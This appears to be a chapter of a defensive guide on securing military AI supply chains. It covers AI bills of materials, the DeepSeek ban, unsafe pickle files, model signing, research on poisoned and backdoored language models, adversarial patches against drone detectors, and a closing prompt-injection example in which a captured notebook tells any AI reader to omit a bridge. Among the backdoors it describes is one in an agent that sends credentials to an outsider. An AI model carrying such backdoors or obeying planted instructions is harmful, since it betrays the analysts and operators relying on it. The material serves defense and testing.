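An ordinary SBOM lists the libraries around a model but gives little information about the model itself. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cyber agencies, published minimum elements for an AI version. Most people call this version an AIBOM, though the Department of Defense's *Glossary of Terms and Acronyms* uses the term "Machine Learning Bill of Materials". The G7 elements add the model's producer, version, fingerprint and lineage (the models it descends from), the origin of each dataset, the security controls, and a link to a hardware list if one exists.

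These elements are voluntary too, and the owner can check some of them much better than others.

| Entry | What the owner can check | What rests on the supplier's word |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Markings, firmware signatures and startup settings on a sample | What is inside the chips |
| Software libraries | Names and versions, with a scanner | Components the scanner doesn't recognize |
| Model file | Its fingerprint | How the developer produced it |
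| Base model | Similarity to published models, if the owner has the weights | Descent from an unpublished model |
| Training data | A sample, if the supplier allows it | That the developer used this data and no other |
| Security test results | The same tests, run again | Tests the supplier ran but didn't report |

The security company Trail of Bits pointed out further limits when the US Army asked industry about AIBOM tools. *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) argues that an AIBOM can't provide a complete security audit, because a fixed list can't capture some aspects of how people train and use a model. The company's *PEO AIBOM RFI Response* adds that an AIBOM can't show which model made a particular prediction. For investigators to find out later which version labeled a bus as a troop carrier, the drone's log has to record the model's fingerprint next to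 its labels.

### The base model and the ban on DeepSeek

Few suppliers train a language model from scratch. Many fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning they continue its training on a smaller dataset for a particular job. The summarizer's owner therefore needs to know which earlier models it was built from, as well as who sold it.

For models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ancestry can make the purchase illegal. In section 1532 of the December 2025 defense act, Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the ban also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, and from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20 percent. Contractors may not use any of this AI to perform a contract with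 the department. The drone's supplier couldn't use a DeepSeek model to label the army's photographs, but could still use one for an unrelated civilian customer. Section 6604 of the same act calls for guidelines to remove DeepSeek from intelligence systems, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress was less strict about other foreign developers. The secretary only had to consider issuing guidance against "covered" AI companies that he determines pose a risk to national security. A company is covered if any of these applies:

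- It is on the Commerce Department's consolidated list of restricted parties or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
- It is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- It is under unmitigated ownership, control or influence by one of those countries.

Section 1532 does not prohibit AI from those four countries outright, although the Congressional Research Service describes it that way. A model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is therefore not automatically illegal under the section. The owner should ask whether the secretary has issued guidance that covers the model, because the ban on contractors would then extend to it.

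The secretary can waive the prohibitions case by case for scientific research, for national security testing and analysis, for operational military activities such as counterterrorism, and for "mission critical functions". He must also take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk. The operational and mission-critical grounds are so broad that a headquarters could argue for a waiver for almost any system it relies on. Waivers for testing are useful because engineers may need copies of DeepSeek's models to recognize them inside other companies' products.

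Recognizing a banned model is difficult. The law firm Freshfields reads the ban as requiring suppliers to look into a model's origins and ownership structure, which works if everyone in the supply chain is honest. A renamed DeepSeek file still matches the published fingerprint, but changing a single weight or compressing the model is enough to break the match. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so an engineer who has both files may still see the resemblance, but a supplier that sells access to a model as an online service doesn't hand over the weights.

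An engineer who doesn't have a model's weights can only look for signs of its origin in its behavior. In 2024, students in the United States withdrew a model after Chinese developers showed that it could read the same ancient bamboo-slip characters as their own model and made the same mistakes. The developers had trained their model to read these characters using unpublished scans. An owner can't count on finding such a clue. A supplier could also train its own model on DeepSeek's answers, which would leave no DeepSeek weights to find.

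The ban's reach is also unclear. Congress covered "successor" AI without defining the term. In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own model. The ban seems to cover these because DeepSeek developed them, although the base model is American. A month later Perplexity, a US company, released a modified version of DeepSeek's R1. An owner would be wise to treat that version as banned because nearly everything in it came from DeepSeek, although a lawyer could argue that Perplexity developed it. The safest contract requires the supplier to name every earlier model that its model was built from and every model whose answers it used in training.

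### Training data

Training data is the hardest entry to check. The G7 group asks for each dataset's sources, its digital fingerprint, and an account of how the developer collected, cleaned and labeled it. An owner can use the fingerprint to confirm that a dataset from the supplier is the one on the list, but not that the developer trained the model on that dataset, or only on that dataset.

Software engineers can solve a similar problem with a reproducible build, in which the customer assembles the program from its listed parts and compares the result with the delivered file. NCSC-NZ suggests the same for models. This is unrealistic for the summarizer, because retraining a large language model would cost many millions of dollars, and two runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights. The drone's model is small enough to retrain. If the new copy performed very differently, the owner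 would have reason to be suspicious, but similar performance wouldn't prove that the supplier's list was complete.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't know all the data a model was trained on. A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model can list the data it used itself, but the original developer may never have published what it used. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can accurately give "web crawling" as the collection method for billions of pages, but the owner learns almost nothing from that entry.

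The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends "know your supplier" checks on every organization in an AI supply chain, covering both ordinary data security and risks specific to AI. For the drone, that includes the civilian company that sold the photographs. The owner can ask who took them and who labeled them, and can check a sample by hand. Sampling is a good way to find careless labeling. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sabotage is harder to find this way because an attacker may change very few labels. If 50 labels in a set of 100,000 were changed, the same sample would have about a 14 percent chance of including one.

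### Model files that run code

Opening some model files can give an attacker control of the computer, even though a model's weights are only numbers. The usual cause is pickle, the standard way to save objects in Python, the language used for most AI work. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the computer carries them out as it opens the file. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so an attacker can add harmful ones that run before the model processes any input.

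SafeTensors, a format that the model-sharing company Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this by storing the weights as plain data, with no instructions for the computer to carry out. NCSC-NZ says that such formats rarely have significant downsides and recommends using them where possible. Developers have been slow to switch. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle models in March 2025. Some 21 percent offered nothing else. Many others kept an old pickle file beside the safe one, so an owner who chooses SafeTensors should delete the pickle copy.

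Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. According to NCSC-NZ, research from 2025 showed that people were still uploading malicious files to popular platforms without security checks flagging them.

Model scanners check for a list of functions known to be dangerous, so an attacker can evade them by using an unlisted function or reaching a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built two harmful test files that passed two leading scanners. A restricted loader, which permits only approved functions, is safer, but it blocked at least one model in 15.4 percent of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they checked. Some software libraries switch it off to keep their models working.

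The tool PickleBall reads the code of the library that made the model and works out which functions a normal file needs. In its developers' test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8 percent of the 252 harmless ones. That is a good result against known attacks, but an owner who needs one of the remaining harmless models couldn't load it with PickleBall.

Requiring the SafeTensors format in the contract is simpler. If the supplier has only a pickle file, staff can convert it on an isolated computer that they wipe afterward. They should also inspect everything that arrives with the weights, because attackers can put harmful code in an installation script or in the program that prepares images for the model. NCSC-NZ warns that attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, which antivirus software may not scan.

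### Signing the drone's model

Once the owner has a file in a safe format, they need to know that nobody changes it on the way to the aircraft. They can check this with the file's digital fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

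A hash alone isn't enough, because an attacker who can replace the model on a download page can replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For a model file M with hash H(M):

s = Sign(private key, H(M))

The recipient computes the hash of the file that arrived, M′, and accepts it only if

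Verify(public key, H(M′), s) = valid

For the drone, the process could run as follows:

1. The supplier finishes the model, computes its hash and signs it with a private key kept in a secure hardware device.
2. The army gets the supplier's public key separately from the file, for example at a meeting, and checks the signature when the model arrives.
3. Army engineers shrink the model to fit the drone's small computer. This changes the hash, so the supplier's signature no longer matches.
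4. The army tests the smaller version and, if it passes, signs that version with its own key.
5. Technicians load the model and its signature onto the drone, which already holds the army's public key in protected memory.
6. At startup, verified boot checks the drone's basic software. That software then hashes the model file and checks the army's signature before loading it.

The last step works without a radio link, because everything the drone needs is on board. The signature has to cover more than the weights. If a separate file maps category 7 to "civilian truck", an attacker could change the labels without touching the model. The army should sign a list of hashes that includes the label file, the settings and the software that prepares the images.

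An old model with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the signed list needs a version number, and the drone has to reject anything older than the version it last approved. If someone steals the army's private key, a drone that is out of contact in flight can't be updated to reject signatures made with that key, so technicians have to update the list of trusted keys before takeoff. The owner must also decide what happens if a check fails, since a drone that doesn't load its model is safe from tampering but can't find launchers. A second signed copy on board would help if the first is only damaged.

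A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that the model was sound when it was signed. In an attack discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence inserted harmful code into SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers received the validly signed update. A model that learned a hidden behavior in training would pass every check listed above, except perhaps the army's own tests.

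### What commercial buyers usually check

A civilian company buying an AI product typically sends the supplier a security questionnaire, scans the software for known vulnerabilities, and accepts a signature if there is one. The questionnaire exposes suppliers that have never thought about security, but buyers seldom verify the answers. The scans are useful, and military teams rely on similar tools. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to sign their models, and Hugging Face doesn't require it. A customer who downloads an unsigned model over an encrypted connection knows only that nobody altered it in transit.

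DoD's recommended controls for AI models go further. They include recording provenance, confirming that components are genuine, checking integrity, authenticating code before installation and preventing files from running code automatically. But a supplier has to follow them only if they are in its contract.

Suppliers decide whether to provide much of what a military owner needs, such as a record of the earlier models a model was built from, a look at the training data, and signed files in a safe format. The drone's supplier may well agree, since the army could be its largest customer. The summarizer's supplier sells the same model to millions of people and has less reason to show its training data to one headquarters.

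## Testing a model for poisoned data and hidden backdoors

An owner who can't inspect all of a supplier's training data can still test the finished model for signs of tampering. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training examples, often to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of launchers under striped tarpaulins to the drone's training data and labels them civilian trucks. The model would recognize other launchers normally, but an enemy crew could make it report a truck by covering their launcher with a striped tarpaulin.

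### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A poisoned model runs on the same software as a sound one. Its hidden behavior comes from weights that may also produce useful behavior, so engineers cannot correct it by fixing faulty lines of code, as they usually can with a flawed program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such hidden behavior as a separate problem from harmful code in a model file, which malware scanners can look for.

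A backdoored model can also pass an accuracy test, because triggers are rare. If the army tests the drone's model on 10,000 photographs and three of them show a striped tarpaulin, the backdoor lowers the score by at most 0.03 percentage points.

Checking the training data by hand can fail too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "clean-label" poisoning, in which no single training example looks suspicious. Other attackers choose an ordinary object, such as a red car, as the trigger, so they don't have to alter any photographs. An attacker with access to the model file can edit the weights instead of the training data, and a signature added afterward won't reveal the change.

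### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a language model's training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute led the study.

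Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean data and ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, while 100 were not. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens, about 600 times less than the share researchers had assumed. That model was also trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not stop the attack from working.

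Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They also cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. The summarizer's base model probably learned from public web pages, so an attacker might poison it without breaking into the supplier's network.

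The study has important limits. Gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice, and the largest model was probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But Reese and colleagues recount that in Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" study, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One kind sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behavior better. The researchers had inserted those backdoors after the initial training, so the two studies don't establish how long a backdoor from poisoned web pages would last.

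Research in 2026 has moved on to more harmful behaviors. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in an AI agent, a model that can operate other software. When the system date is in 2026, the agent sends login credentials to an outsider while doing its normal work. The date is the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to send one. A team that tested the agent in December 2025 with the system clock set correctly would have seen nothing wrong.

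### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. In their setting, a customer hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. An honest company would deliver a model h. The dishonest one delivers a model h̃ that appears the same, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any input x slightly into a new input x′ so that

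h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where +1 and −1 stand for the two categories. If the categories were "launcher" and "truck", the company could turn any launcher into a truck by changing a few details of the photograph.

One of their proofs applies to every classifier, provided the customer can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The company builds a digital signature check into the model and hides valid signatures in the fine details of chosen inputs. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the customer would have to forge a signature, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

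Another proof holds even if the customer can examine all the weights and training data, but it covers only two simple types of model, those that learn from randomly generated features (Random Fourier Features) and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The company trains the model exactly as agreed, except that it tampers with the random numbers used at the start. To tell these from genuine random numbers, the customer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers commonly assume, but have not proved, is too hard for any computer.

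Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that every real backdoor is undetectable. It assumes that the attacker controls the training or the finished model, so it doesn't apply to an outsider who only plants poisoned web pages. The stronger proof doesn't cover large language models or the many-layered networks common in image recognition. Goldwasser and colleagues also thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

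*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) supports part of this view. Kaneko considers attackers who teach a model its trigger rule only through the labels of its training examples. If the model can learn the rule that way, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In tests on four language models, attackers installed an easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 percent. With a hard rule, both sides did no better than guessing.

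The defender in this argument already has some inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an owner testing a new model normally lacks. Kaneko also cites 2024 work in which researchers wrote a cryptographic backdoor directly into a language model's weights, so that a tester with full access could not trigger it. Testing is therefore more promising when an outsider has poisoned an honest supplier's data than when the supplier is the attacker.

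### What the detectors found, and what testers knew

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Teams built detectors, and NIST ran them on collections of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The two best approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a hidden behavior. It needs much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

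NIST gave the teams sample models of the same kind as those in the test and told them which had backdoors. Early rounds supplied many samples, but some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one with a backdoor. The army would not be given such samples for its drone. The drone's model is small, so the army could train its own samples for a detector to learn from, but it would have to guess what kind of backdoor an enemy would choose.

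NIST scored the detectors by how often they rated a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect result. In one language-model round, where every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0. When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, less reliable triggers reduced the typical score by less than 0.05. An enemy might accept a less reliable trigger, because one that hid only a third of its launchers could still be useful.

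Trigger inversion can also produce a picture of the suspected trigger. One group entered its method in a contest where survey participants had to identify each trigger from eight options. They recognized a sandwich 88 percent of the time and a fork 85 percent, but an apple only 3 percent, which is worse than guessing. The method also did poorly on visual-style triggers such as wood grain, which participants recognized 5 percent of the time. The contest used a single model.

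Reese and colleagues report that a detector built for one kind of AI often failed on another. They also found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, which detectors may wrongly flag as sabotage. The program did not cover models with more than 7 billion weights. Its final report calls today's large language models a "security crisis" because they have too many possible inputs for testers to search.

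Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, is meant for language models and requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior. It does require the model's files, so an owner can't use it on a model that the supplier offers only as an online service. The scanner draws on three signs:

- Backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned training examples when prompted with the special markers that normally structure a conversation.
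- A trigger attracts an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes its output much more predictable.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models that always gave a fixed response to their trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It was less reliable on models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights.

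The scanner may also miss a backdoor triggered by a topic or a style of writing. It depends on the model leaking its poisoned training data, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for such leaks in a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The paper did not test the whole scanner.

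*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes a realistic outside tester, who has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data, clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three methods that improve an input step by step never found the planted trigger, and instead found general ways around the model's safety rules.

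A simpler method, which tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But Hughes and colleagues had included the planted trigger in the list and inserted each candidate in the right part of the prompt. A real tester looking for a three-token trigger in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a million billion combinations to try. Hughes and colleagues also found that poisoning could make a model easier to misuse in general. A tester can notice this warning sign without knowing the trigger.

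### How an official should read an alarm

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 95 percent of backdoored models but also flags 5 percent of sound ones. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how common backdoors are. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
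|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models have a backdoor, or 1.9 percent. With p as the share of models that have a backdoor, d as the share of those that the scanner catches, and f as the share of sound models that it flags, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

(p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

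If an authorizing official rejected every flagged model, about 98 percent of the rejected models would therefore be sound. Treating an alarm as a reason to investigate makes more sense. If the scanner suggests a trigger, the team can try it and see whether the model's answers change, which is much stronger evidence than a score. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance of a backdoor would rise to about 27 percent. That figure assumes the two scanners make unrelated mistakes, but a natural trojan could easily fool both.

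The supplier's history also affects the calculation. If intelligence suggests that a foreign service had access to the training data, the official might put the chance of a backdoor at 10 percent before the scan. An alarm would then raise it to 68 percent.

In the table, a model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of containing a backdoor. The real chance could be higher, because this figure assumes the scanner would catch 95 percent of whatever backdoors an enemy might choose. Microsoft has published its scanning method, so a state attacker can test a poisoned model against it before releasing the model. Real false-alarm rates are also uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flags one sound model in five would still clear 13 sound models in a row about one time in 18.

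Congress told the department to write testing standards that protect its AI against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which would include backdoors, but did not say how many backdoors a test must catch. Until the department publishes a standard, the approval file should state which kinds of backdoor the scanner has been tested on, how large the test models were and what the testers knew in advance, because a result of "no backdoor found" means little without those details.

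### Defenses that don't depend on finding the backdoor

The owner can control the training data more tightly. DoD already requires its organizations to protect the integrity of training data at every stage of a system's life. For the drone, the army could take its own photographs and have two separate teams each label all of them. This roughly doubles the cost of labeling, but an attacker who wants to plant a false label then needs someone on both teams. Labeling the photographs twice doesn't stop clean-label poisoning. For the summarizer, the army can control only the documents it uses for fine-tuning, because nobody can check billions of web pages by hand.

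The army can also retrain the drone's model from scratch on data it controls, which removes any backdoor that came from the old data. It should generate the starting random numbers itself, because of the attack that Goldwasser and colleagues described. The new model needs a full set of tests and may be less accurate than the supplier's. The summarizer is too expensive to retrain from scratch, so its owner could only continue training it on clean text. That weakens some backdoors, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can build one that survives further training. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because attempts to remove a backdoor can leave part of it in place and still damage the model's normal performance.

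In principle, a supplier could prove mathematically that it followed an agreed training procedure. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, and doesn't solve the problem if the supplier also designs the procedure. They also considered adding random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the owner knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and noise strong enough to hide a striped tarpaulin would probably hide the launcher too.

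The army could compare the drone's model with one from an unrelated supplier and send disagreements to an analyst. Running the second model at headquarters would avoid adding weight to the aircraft, but the drone would have to send photographs over the radio as well as labels. If there are only two possible labels, each model mislabels 5 percent of vehicles, and their mistakes are unrelated, the models will disagree on about 9.5 percent of vehicles, so an analyst would have to check about 48 in every 500. The comparison also fails if both suppliers bought the same poisoned photographs or started from the same base model. Comparing models is harder still for the summarizer, because two good summaries of the same reports can differ in wording and emphasis.

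Finally, the owner can limit the actions the model can trigger. If the summarizer can't send messages or open other programs, a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* can't send credentials out. If it needs those functions, separate software can inspect each action before it happens, a defense the same researchers tested. These limits reduce automation and leave more work to people. For the drone, a person can look at the photograph before anyone acts on a launcher label, which takes time when the launcher may be about to move.

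These limits do little against a backdoor that makes the model miss something. If the drone labels a launcher as a truck, nobody has a reason to look at the photograph. To catch such errors, the army would have to give analysts a random sample of the vehicles labeled as trucks. If the analysts checked 5 percent of those vehicles and the backdoor had hidden ten launchers, they would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one.

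## Testing the system against hostile inputs

A model that nobody tampered with before delivery can still fail when an enemy controls its inputs. For example, the enemy can paint trucks that a drone will photograph, or write documents that a summarizer will read once they are captured. Neither attack requires access to the supplier or to the army's network. The system's owner can test how well it resists such attacks by using a red team, a group of testers who play the enemy and try to make the system fail.

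### How a small change can mislead an image model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gives a different answer. If x is a photograph, f(x) the model's label for it and δ the change, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size the tester allows. Testers often measure size as the biggest change to any single pixel. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so with ε = 4 no pixel may get more than four steps lighter or darker, which most people wouldn't notice.

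Such small changes can work because a model combines evidence from many pixels, 409,600 of them in a 640 by 640 photograph. Random changes of a few steps mostly cancel out, but an attacker who knows the model's weights can choose the directions of the changes so that they all push the result the same way.

To mislead the drone's model with tiny pixel changes, the enemy has to alter the image file after the camera takes the picture, for example by breaking into the drone's ground station. The model is also harder to mislead than a simple classifier, because it locates vehicles as well as naming them. Such detectors generally resist tiny pixel changes better than classifiers do, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026).

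An enemy crew on the ground is more likely to put something on the truck, such as a printed pattern (researchers call this an adversarial patch). The crew can make the patch as bright as they like, but it changes only the part of the picture it covers. A model that passes a test with ε = 4 may therefore still fail against a patch.

### Why a patch loses strength outdoors

Most researchers test patches by pasting them into digital pictures. On a real truck, the patch is limited by the colors a printer can reproduce and the size of the roof, and the camera blurs fine detail from a distance. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed their patches around these limits. At the intended altitude, each camera pixel covered about 5.6 centimeters of the vehicle, so the camera could not resolve finer detail.

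In simulations, a patch's success depended heavily on the camera's height and angle. With the camera almost directly above, a patch succeeded against one vehicle-outlining model 69 percent of the time at 19 to 30 meters, but only 4 percent of the time at 50 to 63 meters. Across all heights, the success rate fell from 29 percent when the camera pointed nearly straight down to zero when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

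An owner who tests a detector only on digital pictures may prepare for the wrong attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also filmed printed patches on real cars, from a building at about 40 meters and from a drone at about 60 meters. In digital pictures, strips placed around a car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by an average of 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for a sheet on the roof. On a real street, the roof sheet worked better, cutting confidence by 66 to 80 percent, compared with 25 to 57 percent for the strips.

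These effects are large, but Woo and Lee used YOLOv3, a fairly old detector, and had full access to it when they designed the patches. Lowering the detector's confidence also doesn't always hide a car, since a detector still reports anything above its threshold. In one sunny test at 60 meters, the roof sheet reduced confidence by only 25 percent.

Part of the effect comes from covering the roof, whatever the pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a roof sheet with a random pattern cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20 percent, and the designed pattern cut it to 6. Shrestha and colleagues found that an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of their patches' success against object detectors. The army should therefore include plain sheets in its tests, both to measure how much the designed pattern adds and because an enemy crew may get much of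 the benefit from an ordinary tarpaulin.

Camouflage that covers the whole vehicle may work better than a patch. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent for camouflage on a 1:18 scale car, depending on the type of model attacked. Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed patches on toy-sized vehicles, and none of the 21 attempts within their simulated range of heights succeeded. The two experiments used different vehicles, detectors and distances, so the difference in success rates doesn't measure the advantage of full camouflage. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their physical result to full-size vehicles, because a scale model reproduces the viewing geometry but not the surface finish, the air between camera and vehicle, or the movement of an aircraft.

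The effect of weather is also uncertain. When Woo and Lee designed patches using simulated rain, snow and fog, the patches reduced the detector's confidence less but its accuracy slightly more. Their outdoor tests covered sun and shade, so they don't show how a wet or muddy patch performs.

A second sensor should make the attack harder, because a pattern that works in color may not show up as heat. The drone in this example has only a color camera, and a thermal one would add weight and cost. It would not be a complete defense, since researchers have made clothing that misleads thermal detectors even when the wearer moves. In answer to a question about a drone with color and thermal cameras, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tells prospective red teams to consider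 effects on several sensors.

Human observers may also miss the next generation of patterns. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute arranged ordinary camouflage colors to mislead a person detector. On computer-generated people, the detector's score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.70 with a random pattern to 0.26 with a designed one in the same night-time colors. The patterns also worked against related detectors not used in designing them, which matters because the drone's supplier probably started from a published model. But changing the colors largely removed the effect, so fading or poor printing might too. The researchers left physical tests for later work.

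*The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found most adversarial patches easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide. The army could train a second model to look for patches and send any photograph containing one to an analyst. An enemy could respond by sticking patches on sheds and empty trailers to waste the analyst's time.

### What DARPA and the battlefield have shown

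Russian forces have painted trucks with zebra stripes to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). The painters don't need to know how the drone's model works. The stripes may work because the trucks no longer look like those in its training data. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain a model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks (quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). Nobody has published a measurement of how many drones the stripes misled.

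Retraining helps the army only if it can get the new model onto its drones quickly. Engineers must collect the pictures, retrain the model, test it again, sign it and load it, while the enemy only has to apply more paint. The time this takes is worth measuring in an exercise before the drone enters service.

DARPA has run two programs on these problems. One of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2020 and looked for defenses against broad classes of attack, because researchers kept breaking defenses designed for a single known attack. Its teams produced shared test software and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Developers can use these to compare defenses, but GARD did not deliver a defense that stops every patch.

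SABER, the newer program, aims to build a red team for complete battlefield systems. DARPA says that researchers usually test attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's program manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says the team should look for ways to attack the surroundings, sensors, data links and development process as well as the model. For example, an enemy might jam a drone's navigation so that it flies higher than planned, and show it a painted truck at the same time.

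SIGNAL Media describes a two-year plan for DARPA's SABER program, with four months of preparation, nine months of exercises on unmanned ground vehicles, a similar round on drones, and a final stage to write up the methods. In February 2026 BAE Systems had a SABER contract worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA does not appear to have published any results. Older military trials add little. The United States, Britain and Australia red-teamed robotic vehicles under simulated electronic attack in late 2023, but Cooper's *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (2024) gives no failure rates. The drone's authorizing official therefore has no public figure for a comparable military system and needs tests of the drone itself.

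### Instructions hidden in a document

An attacker can target the summarizer with text rather than paint. Suppose soldiers capture a notebook containing a sentence that tells any AI reading it to leave out all mention of a certain bridge, and a translator quotes that sentence in a report. If the summarizer follows the instruction, its summary will omit the bridge. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker is the author of a document and the user is an honest analyst. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker.

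A language model can follow instructions planted in a report because it receives the analyst's request and the reports as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the request priority, but this learned tendency can fail. In a database, by contrast, programmers can keep commands and data separate, so the software never runs a customer's surname as a command.

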